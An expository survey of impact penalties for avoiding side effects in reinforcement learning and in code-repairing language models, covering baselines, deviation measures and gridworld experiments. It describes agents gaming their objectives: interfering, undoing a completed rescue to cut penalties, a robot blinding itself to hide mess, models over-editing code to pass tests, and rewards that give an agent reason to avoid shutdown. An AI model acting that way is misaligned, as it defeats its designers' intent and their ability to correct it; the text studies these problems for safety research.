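# Penalising unnecessary changes to avoid side effects: impact penalties in reinforcement learning and in language models

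## Side effects and the idea of penalising change

An impact penalty, sometimes called an impact regulariser, reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed its environment compared with some reference point. It is meant to prevent side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task doesn't require and its reward doesn't account for. Researchers developed the idea from about 2015 onwards, mostly using simulated agents that move around small grids. Since 2025, others have applied a very similar idea to language models, which often change far more of a program than they need to when fixing a bug.

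Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two examples to show what such a penalty has to achieve. In the first, an agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent must make an omelette. Without a penalty, the first agent breaks the vase and the second breaks eggs, both of which are irreversible. But the first agent could have walked around the vase and taken slightly longer, whereas making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A good penalty prevents the first agent from breaking the vase and still allows the second to make the omelette, without the designer having to mention vases or eggs in the penalty.

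### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agents in these examples learn by reinforcement, and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step the agent is in some state, which in the simplest setting fully describes the situation at that moment. The agent takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time.

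Most of the early experiments took place in gridworlds, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes as boards of cells rather like a chessboard. The agent occupies one cell and moves left, right, up or down. In that paper's versions, the agent earns 50 points for entering the goal cell, which ends the episode, and loses one point for every step, so shorter routes score higher.

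Another way to favour speed is discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the outset, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. If the path through a vase takes 15 steps and the path round it takes 17, the agent gains about 0.02 by taking the shorter path, which is enough reason to break the vase.

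The value of a state is the discounted total reward an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. A Q-value is the discounted total reward it can expect if it first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. The action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state's value, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

Work on side effects usually also assumes that the agent can take an action that does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this action the "noop" and define it as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. Designers can compare the effects of any other action with those of the noop, and the difference is a natural first guess at what the agent itself has changed.

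### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that if a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A policy's score is the sum of its rewards, and the state of the vase doesn't affect that sum, so a policy that knocks the vase over scores higher if it does even slightly better on the task. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective that focuses on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

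A negative reward for breaking the vase stops the robot from breaking it. But the same robot could short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer is unlikely to think of every such disruption. Leike and colleagues judged explicit lists labour-intensive and brittle. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered much more powerful systems, for which the list has to grow with the system's abilities. Such a system could filter spam by shutting down the internet. A goal that forbids killing people soon needs a clause against imprisoning them, then another about their happiness and liberty.

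An agent with side effects does move the box, whereas an agent that hacks its reward scores well without doing what the designer wanted. A cleaning robot hacks its reward, for example, if it switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) limit the term "side effects" to effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward. This excludes damage caused by poor learning. More training only makes the agent take the shortcut through the vase more reliably. Leike and colleagues test for side effects by training the agent on a visible reward and grading it on a second "performance function", hidden from the agent, that also counts the damage.

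Lindner and colleagues split the reward a designer really wants into a task part, which covers the job itself, and an environment part, which covers how the agent should behave in its surroundings whatever the job. The task part is fairly easy to write, because the designer built the agent for that job and has thought about it. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, contrast what to do with "the much larger space of what not to do".

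Several of these authors connect the difficulty with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about actions in formal logic needs statements about what each action leaves alone as well as what it changes. For example, a program told only that moving a box changes the box's position cannot infer that the walls keep their colour, which is obvious to a person. Shah and colleagues note a similar burden in formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, where engineers must spell out the many quantities that a program does not change. The consequences of an omission are worse in reinforcement learning, where a missing term in the reward leaves the agent free to do damage, than in logic, where a missing statement leaves the program unable to draw a conclusion.

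### Putting a price on change

The impact penalty is an attempt to supply the environment part without writing it out. Its general form, which according to Lindner and colleagues covers most of the proposals in the literature, is

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation(state, baseline)

The designer of an impact penalty chooses a baseline, a deviation measure and a penalty strength. The baseline is the state that the actual state is compared with, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty strength λ (some authors write β or μ) sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

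The vase and the omelette show how this can work. Suppose that breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 1, that the agent is penalised once for it, and that the omelette, like arrival at point B, is worth about 0.86 after discounting. Breaking the vase gains 0.02, so any λ much above 0.02 makes the detour the better choice. Breaking the eggs gains 0.86, so the omelette remains worthwhile until λ approaches that figure. Between those values, the same penalty deters the agent from breaking the vase but not the eggs. The deviation measure counts both breakages equally, so the difference comes entirely from the task reward, as Krakovna and colleagues intended. If the route through the vase had saved hundreds of steps, the agent might therefore well have broken it despite the penalty.

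Much of the earlier work on safe reinforcement learning used constraints to forbid damage, and a policy may never violate a constraint. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but they are too rigid as a general rule against side effects. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot break eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) add in *Conservative Agency* that designers cannot count on being able to specify all the relevant constraints.

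A penalty is more flexible than a constraint because it trades task success against disruption at a set rate, but this means that enough reward can outweigh any amount of disruption. Armstrong and Levinstein recognised this problem early. Their formula was U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task and R measures impact. They proposed capping u at a level the system could approach without much difficulty and leaving R unbounded, so that past a certain point no further success could offset further impact. The formulas of Krakovna and colleagues and of Turner and colleagues have no such cap. Amodei and colleagues also mention giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, which would behave more like a constraint.

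### Why change can stand in for harm

Many changes are welcome and most do not matter, so penalising change in general requires some reason to think that it is a tolerable proxy for harm. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that everything an agent does or fails to do has some physical effect on the whole future, and that they actually want "no important impact".

The usual reason for penalising change is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Amodei and colleagues therefore expect side effects to be negative on average, since they push the environment away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences. Shah and colleagues use the same idea to infer preferences from the state of the world. Suppose a robot starts work in a room where a woman, Alice, has been walking about for some time, and a fragile vase in the middle is still intact. Relatively few of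 the ways she could have moved around would have left it whole, so she was probably taking care to avoid it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that penalising large changes is a "coarse approximation" of the missing part of the reward that concerns the environment.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how coarse a penalty on change is. In it, a toy train stops after ten steps without a fresh battery. Its owner wants it to keep running, but the task reward is only for standing at a certain door. The researchers tested one penalty on any departure from the scene's starting features and another on losing access to other states. Both penalised putting a battery into the train as a side effect, and neither agent kept the train running. An agent using the researchers' proposed method, which infers people's wishes from the initial state, did keep it running. In another room, the vase stood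 far from any route Alice would have taken, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. The agent using the proposed method broke the vase, while both penalised agents left it intact. The environments were tiny and their features hand-picked, but the results fit the argument. A penalty on change blocks some improvements that people want, but it also protects things about which the agent has no evidence.

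Turner and colleagues offer a different justification, which depends less on the current state being good. They treat design as a series of rounds in which the designer supplies a reward, watches the agent make mistakes, and corrects the reward. Most mistakes do little harm, and the serious ones are those that no later correction can undo. Their example is a factory robot that breaks equipment which could have made many kinds of product. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a wide range of goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has yet specified it. On this reading, λ roughly represents how strongly the designer suspects that the current reward is wrong.

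Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is dated 2015 and appeared online in 2017. Between those dates, Amodei and colleagues listed the impact regulariser among several possible answers to side effects. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, a measure of how much harder it has become to reach other states. In 2019, Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Naiff and Goel's review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), described low impact as the "do nothing else" part of a task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP and adjusts λ while the system runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

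### Language models as agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In Murphy's description of this process as reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The reward is zero until the text is complete, and then the whole text receives a single score.

When a model writes programs, the reward can come from tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model on mathematics, logic and coding problems with rewards based on fixed rules. For competition programming, the reward came from running the model's code against predefined test cases.

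The training method was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate values, typically one about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, grades them all, and computes the advantage of answer *i* from the group alone:

advantage of answer *i* = (reward of answer *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

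DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers to each question. If 4 of them pass their tests and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25, and each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 while each failing answer gets about −0.6. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely.

GRPO includes a penalty, with a coefficient β, on how far the model's token probabilities drift from those of a reference model. This penalty limits change in the model. It does not measure what the model's answer does to a user's program, so it is not an impact penalty, though the two are easy to confuse.

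A reward based only on tests leaves out the size of the edit, just as the box-moving reward leaves out the vase. A repair that changes one line and a repair that rewrites the whole function earn the same reward if both pass, and within a group they receive the same advantage. Training with such a reward can still make edits larger. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) trained models to repair code in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, with a reward for correctness only. As training went on, the repairs were correct more often, but the edits also grew, until the measured edit cost passed 0.6. According to the paper, the models were making large modifications to hit on a correct solution instead of locating the error. If so, rewriting made a correct solution slightly more likely, and that was enough for training to favour it, much as Amodei and colleagues had predicted for robots.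 An edit penalty, which reduces the reward according to the size of the edit, would give the smaller of two passing repairs the higher advantage.

An impact penalty is meant to discourage unnecessary changes, meaning changes that the task, as the user intends it, doesn't require. The definition has to include the user's intention because the size of a change doesn't show whether it was necessary. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) defines over-editing as a functionally correct repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. It applies the term only to local repairs, and excludes architectural refactoring, new features and open-ended generation, where the user wants a broad rewrite and a large edit is necessary. Tests don't show whether a change was necessary either. A model can add sixty lines of unrequested input checks and still pass every test, and an edit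 that no test covers may be exactly what the user wanted.

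## Choosing the baseline for comparison

Researchers have mostly tried three baselines: the state the agent started in, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, and the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action. The choice matters because an agent can lower its penalty by moving the world towards the baseline by any means. A poor baseline can therefore give the agent a reason to do damage that it would have had no reason to do without a penalty.

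### The starting state

The simplest choice is to compare every later state with the state of the world when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues note that some methods for safe exploration already did this, by training the agent to keep its starting state within reach. This baseline works well if only the agent can change its surroundings, since the agent must then have caused any difference from the start.

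The environment usually changes on its own too. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the hands of a clock move whatever the agent does, and a baseline that uses the starting state can count that movement against the agent.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to show what can happen when the baseline is the starting state. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats the sushi if it arrives. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it walks through the dish's square and knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent is penalised. It can avoid this penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the sushi reaches the person.

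This is interference. The agent stops a change that others would have caused, because the penalty counts the change as a deviation. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, so the agent's score depends only on the penalty. If any policy then scores better than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere. The starting-state baseline fails the test in Sushi, because an idle agent is penalised for the eaten meal and an agent that removes the dish is penalised less.

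### What would have happened without the agent

The inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the actual state with the state that would exist at the same moment if the agent had done nothing since the start. Armstrong and Levinstein introduced the comparison with a more literal baseline, the world where nobody ever successfully turns the AI on. Later experiments replaced that world with one where the agent is present but takes the noop action at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two worlds can differ slightly, because even an idle agent can affect its surroundings.

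In Sushi, the person also eats the meal in the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen and would be penalised for preventing it. But the same comparison gives the wrong result when the agent's task is to prevent something. In a second gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every step after the rescue.

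The agent can score higher by undoing its work. For example, suppose the rescue earns 50 points, 17 steps of the episode remain, and the penalty is 2 points for each step the vase is safe. If the agent leaves the vase where it is, it loses 34 points and ends with 16. If it puts the vase back on the belt within two steps, the vase breaks, but the agent loses only 4 points and ends with 46.

Changing the penalty strength doesn't solve this. If the penalty is *p* points per step, the agent avoids 15*p* points of penalty by putting the vase back, so it gains from doing so whenever *p* is above zero. And once *p* exceeds about 2.9, the penalty for a lasting rescue is larger than the 50 points the rescue earns, so even an agent that couldn't put the vase back would score higher by letting it break.

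In offsetting, the agent undoes the result of its own actions to reduce the penalty. Turner and colleagues compare it to a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

### Comparing one action at a time

Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the motive to offset. At each step, the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action, so it includes the effects of everything the agent did earlier.

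In the vase example, the agent is penalised once for the rescue, in the same step that earns it the 50 points. At the next step, the vase would stay off the belt if the agent did nothing, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty. Putting it back would be a new deviation and would be penalised too. If the penalty is 2 points for rescuing the vase and 2 for putting it back, the agent ends with 48 points if it leaves the vase safe and 46 if it puts it back. The penalty for the rescue could be much larger without changing this order, because the agent can't recover points it has already lost.

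Turner and colleagues also interpret each baseline as an assumption about what already suits people. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world is in good order when the agent starts. One who uses the inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way are good. One who uses stepwise inaction assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people adjust to a new machine.

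However, the stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is at first intact both in the actual state and in the baseline, where the agent is still holding it. By the time the vase hits the ground, the baseline starts from a state in which the vase was already falling, so it breaks there too. The two states never differ in whether the vase is broken, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

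Inaction rollouts fix this problem. An inaction rollout simulates what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. The designer compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the baseline state. When the agent drops the vase, it breaks in the first rollout and stays in the agent's hand in the second, so the penalty applies at the moment of the drop.

Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later time step, which is easy to compute but misses any damage that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every future step, weighting the comparison *k* steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, permanent damage that begins two steps later counts 98% as much as immediate damage, and if it begins 100 steps later, it counts 37% as much.

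Rollouts require a model that predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one. Rollouts can also exaggerate harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that is considering a jump. In the rollout it jumps and then does nothing, so it can't prepare for its landing, and the penalty includes a fall that the real agent would have avoided. They suggest running the rollout with a policy other than doing nothing, such as the agent's current policy.

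### Tests on the conveyor belts

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with several deviation measures. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate Q-value for each pair of state and action and updates it from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour. A failure means that none of the eight strengths reliably produced the desired behaviour.

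The scores are scaled so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the Sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment. These two environments therefore test whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour that an ordinary agent mostly avoids, not whether it prevents side effects.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail; unreachability passes | All measures pass |
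| Inaction | All measures pass | Most measures fail; undiscounted measures that count only losses pass |
| Stepwise inaction | All measures pass | All measures pass |

With the starting-state baseline, the agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. The agent that used the third measure, unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, passed because the starting state of this gridworld can't be reached whatever the agent does. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum, and interfering couldn't lower it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, an account of these results on the *AI Alignment Forum*, describes this pass as "arguably, for the wrong reason".

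The inaction baseline produced offsetting in the vase environment, as the arithmetic predicts, except when the penalty used undiscounted relative reachability and counted only losses. A discounted measure treats a state as less reachable if it takes more steps to get there. After the rescue, states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than they are in the baseline, which produces a small penalty at every step. An undiscounted measure registers only whether the agent can reach a state at all. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this measure registers no loss, and the agent has nothing to offset. But the rescue also makes some states reachable that the baseline rules out, and when Krakovna and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses, the agent put the vase back. When attainable utility counted only losses, the agent avoided offsetting some of the time, which the researchers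 attributed to training that hadn't fully converged.

Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline was therefore the only alternative that matched the best stepwise penalties across these tests and a third test, in which the agent had to push a box. But it penalises only irreversible changes, so a robot that piled all the furniture in the hallway would receive no penalty as long as it could put everything back. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes too needs the stepwise baseline. A separate comparison by Turner and colleagues found the same pattern of interference and offsetting.

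### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines depend on what happens when the agent does nothing, and doing nothing is sometimes disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalised for the spill. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that requires a sequence of actions that is harmful to interrupt.

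Going back to the baseline of inaction from the start helps if the car was parked when the agent took over, because the baseline is then a parked car. But as Lindner and colleagues observe, this doesn't work if the agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, since the car is already moving.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is, partly because they want different things from a baseline. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalised for outcomes it didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baselines in this literature as reference points for measuring impact, not as standards of good performance.

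The default view is reasonable in the sushi example, but it doesn't fix the stepwise baseline's problem in the driving example. The car is approaching the bend because the agent drove it there, yet the stepwise baseline treats the resulting crash as something that would have happened anyway. A better default might be to follow the road, but designers would then have to write one default for driving, another for surgery, and so on, which is the kind of work the penalty was supposed to spare them. In an online discussion with Krakovna, Turner suggested training a simple policy to represent normal behaviour and using it in place of the noop.

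Inaction is also a poor baseline in chaotic environments, where small causes have large effects. If just moving around eventually changes the weather, almost every action leads to a very different world from the one in which the agent stood still. Lindner and colleagues argue that a strong penalty would then stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one might allow serious harm along with the harmless changes. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences more accurately, because it foresees more of the differences.

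One proposal is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. The probability of each state given the agent's actions is compared with its probability given inaction, with both averaged over every outside disturbance. Armstrong and Levinstein's original baseline was already a probability distribution of this kind. But Krakovna and colleagues gave an example in 2020 that suggests averages aren't enough. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase on 10% of occasions. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and leave the vase alone on the others. If the agent only had to match the overall probability of a broken vase, it could stop the person every time and break the vase itself on one in nine of the other occasions. The researchers would prefer to compare each history with its own counterfactual by fixing the random numbers that drive the environment, but they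 don't see how to do that outside a simulation.

### Offsetting that people want

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, but some offsetting is desirable. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. The agent should close the door behind it, which means undoing one of its own actions.

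With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it, because in the rollout the wind blows in and breaks the vase. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes both the open door and the coming breakage, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door would use up a step and could bring a further penalty for departing from the default, so the agent leaves it open. With inaction from the start, the baseline is a house with a closed door and an intact vase, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

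Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gave a more alarming version in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent is driving a car towards a pedestrian who is crossing at a red light. It has already accelerated, and the car will keep going at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. The agent incurred the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerated. From then on the collision is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for driving on and would probably be penalised for braking.

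In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said she had at first concluded that the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but examples like the door changed her mind. Whether the agent should offset an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should leave the rescued vase alone, because keeping the vase safe was the purpose of the task. The stepwise baseline discourages offsetting in both cases and the other inaction baseline encourages it in both, so each is wrong in one case.

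### Judging the agent by future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. A broken vase, for example, can't hold flowers. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out an unknown future task. That task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

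By itself this reward encourages interference, because saving the sushi keeps sushi-related tasks possible. So the researchers added an imaginary reference agent. It follows the default policy from the start of the episode for as many steps as the real agent has taken, and then both pursue the same future task. The real agent earns the reward only when both have arrived. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome, the value of a future task is

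γ^max(*n*, *n*′)

where *n* is the number of steps the real agent would need and *n*′ the number the reference agent would need.

If the person eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that involves it. That task is worth zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish. Now suppose the reference agent could reach a state with an intact vase in 10 steps. With γ = 0.99, that task is worth about 0.90 to the real agent if it could also get there within 10 steps, with nothing extra for getting there sooner. The task is worth nothing if the real agent has broken the vase.

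Krakovna and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments no policy earns more of this extra reward than the default policy, so the reward creates no incentive to interfere. They also showed that in these environments it gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The method therefore mainly offers a new way to derive relative reachability, and it returns to the baseline of inaction from the start.

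In their Sushi tests, agents interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. A version that estimated the values with a small neural network, which would be more practical in larger environments, interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it. The tests covered side effects and interference but not the front door or the rescued vase, so the case for returning to the older baseline relies on worked examples.

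### Rewarding the completed task

Going back to inaction from the start as the baseline also means that the agent once more puts the vase back on the belt after rescuing it. Krakovna and colleagues propose to prevent this through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every step at which the task remains complete instead of once for completing it. If the 50 points for the rescue are spread over the remaining 17 steps, the agent gains about 2.9 points a step and loses 2 to the penalty. Leaving the vase safe still yields 16 points in total, but putting it back after two steps now yields only about 2. They argue that it is reasonable to leave this problem to the task reward, since the task reward is meant to specify what the agent should achieve.

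Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a completed task can have harmful consequences, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore those consequences. Second, many tasks have no moment of completion, and the agent collects reward as it goes along. Third, an agent that earns points for as long as the task stays complete has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the vase example, an agent that has already received its 50 points loses nothing by being shut down, whereas one that earns 2.9 points a step loses the points it would have earned in the remaining steps. This last objection seems the most serious, because a reward meant to prevent a broken vase could make the agent harder to correct.

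There is also a practical difficulty, which Daniel Filan raised when he interviewed Krakovna on AXRP. If an AI system discovers a cure for cancer, people live longer and do many things they otherwise wouldn't have done. All of this differs from what would have happened without the system, and a designer could hardly list it in the task reward. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and said she had no good answer.

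Other proposals try to protect the results of a task without changing how the reward works. Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline, but a door opened on the way to the shop is included only once the agent has finished its errand. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, and it still needs rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to find the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent would be forbidden from undoing those consequences but could still undo its other effects. Someone must supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

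Naiff and Goel propose comparing whole plans over a limited period. This allows the agent to close a door it has just opened but gives it no reason to reverse something it did long ago. Other people may since have made decisions that depend on that older change, so reversing it could do more harm than leaving it. In the interview, Krakovna described a related problem with using inaction from the start as the baseline for a long-running agent. The world in which the agent never acted grows steadily less like the real one, so the comparison becomes less relevant.

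In 2021, Krakovna still regarded the choice of baseline as an open question and thought it might have no elegant answer. The stepwise baseline has remained in use despite the front-door example. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the original reasons, namely that the agent is penalised only once for each action and not at all for doing nothing.

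## Measuring how far the agent has departed from the baseline

The earliest deviation measures directly compared the actual state with the baseline state. Later ones compare what the agent could still do from each state, which comes closer to what people mean by damage but takes much more computation.

### Comparing the states directly

A designer can describe each state by a list of features, such as the position of every object in a room, and add up the differences:

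deviation = Σ |feature *i* in the actual state − feature *i* in the baseline|

The measured deviation depends heavily on which features are on the list. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a spinning fan is constantly changing if the feature is the angle of its blades, but not changing at all if the feature is whether it is on. The units also matter, since sliding a vase one metre along a shelf is a deviation of 1 in metres and 1,000 in millimetres. If breaking the vase only changes a "broken" feature from 0 to 1, a robot whose designer chose millimetres is penalised more for moving the vase two millimetres than for breaking it.

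Armstrong and Levinstein tried to make the choice of features matter less by using millions or even billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Their penalty is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values:

R = max |P(values | AI on) − P(values | AI off)|

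The individual variables don't have to measure anything people care about. The hope is that even a very powerful system couldn't make sweeping changes without affecting some of them. The designer still has to leave out any variable that changes merely because the AI is running, such as its electricity consumption.

The size of a physical change is a poor guide to its importance. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that in a billion years the planets are far from their expected orbits. Killing every human being would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Lindner and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a chemical plant whose controller loses reward in proportion to the mass of waste released. The controller would choose a reaction that produces one kilogram of poison over one that produces five kilograms of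 oxygen. Changing the penalty strength doesn't help, because a strong penalty shuts the plant down and a weak one still favours the poison.

### Unreachability

Another approach is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, and the maximum is over all policies. If the agent can never get there, the reachability is 0. The unreachability measure is then

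deviation = 1 − R(actual state; baseline)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent has moved a chair that it could put back in five steps. The deviation is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. If it has broken a vase that it can't mend, the deviation is 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), only irreversible changes count, so the deviation for moving the chair is 0.

This measure needs no list of features and no units, but it doesn't distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones. Breaking one vase gives the maximum value of 1, so breaking a hundred gives no more. Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper on future tasks that, in the omelette example, an agent that has broken an egg would incur no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

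The Box environment, a gridworld from Leike and colleagues, tests for this. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. But after moving it back, the agent is on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum whichever way the agent pushes.

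Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent 50 points for reaching the goal and took away 1 point for each step. On a scale from 0 (the corner) to 1 (the safe route), agents penalised using unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as an agent with no penalty. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three. The choice of baseline made no difference here, so the failure came from the measure alone.

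The 2020 paper found the same problem in Soko-coin, a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and boxes stand in its way. A coin disappears when the agent picks it up, so the task itself makes the starting state unreachable. The researchers tested an agent with an extra reward for being able to return to the start. It pushed every box into an irrecoverable position in both the two-box and three-box versions, as did an agent with no extra reward.

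### Relative reachability

Relative reachability solves this problem by considering every state instead of only the baseline. For each state *x*, it compares how reachable *x* is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the actual state, and averages the losses:

deviation = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; x) − R(actual; x), 0)

With the max(…, 0), states that have become easier to reach count as zero. The result can't be negative, and it is zero if every state is at least as reachable from the current state as from the baseline.

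For example, suppose a room contains three vases, each of which is intact or broken, and nothing else can change. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. The baseline is the state with all three intact, from which the agent can reach all eight by breaking the right vases. A broken vase stays broken, so each breakage halves the number of states within reach. Without discounting, the measures give:

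| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 |

The relative reachability penalty rises with each vase the agent breaks, so an agent that has broken one still has a reason to spare the others. In the Box environment, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. Pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable, so the agent does that even though the route is longer.

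Relative reachability also depends on which states the agent has lost. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, in which the first would have broken anyway, but the agent saves it and breaks the second. The agent can reach two states whether or not it intervenes, so a simple count of reachable states would show no change. Relative reachability gives 0.25, because the agent can no longer reach one of the four states, the one in which only the first vase is broken.

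They use a similar case to argue against a measure based on empowerment, an information-theoretic quantity for how much control an agent has over its future. If the agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and broke the vase in the process, its empowerment could stay the same. Amodei and colleagues had considered penalising empowerment itself, and found that a button that cuts the power to a million houses would count as only one bit of empowerment. The agent could also lower its empowerment by destroying a vase, since it would lose the option of breaking it later.

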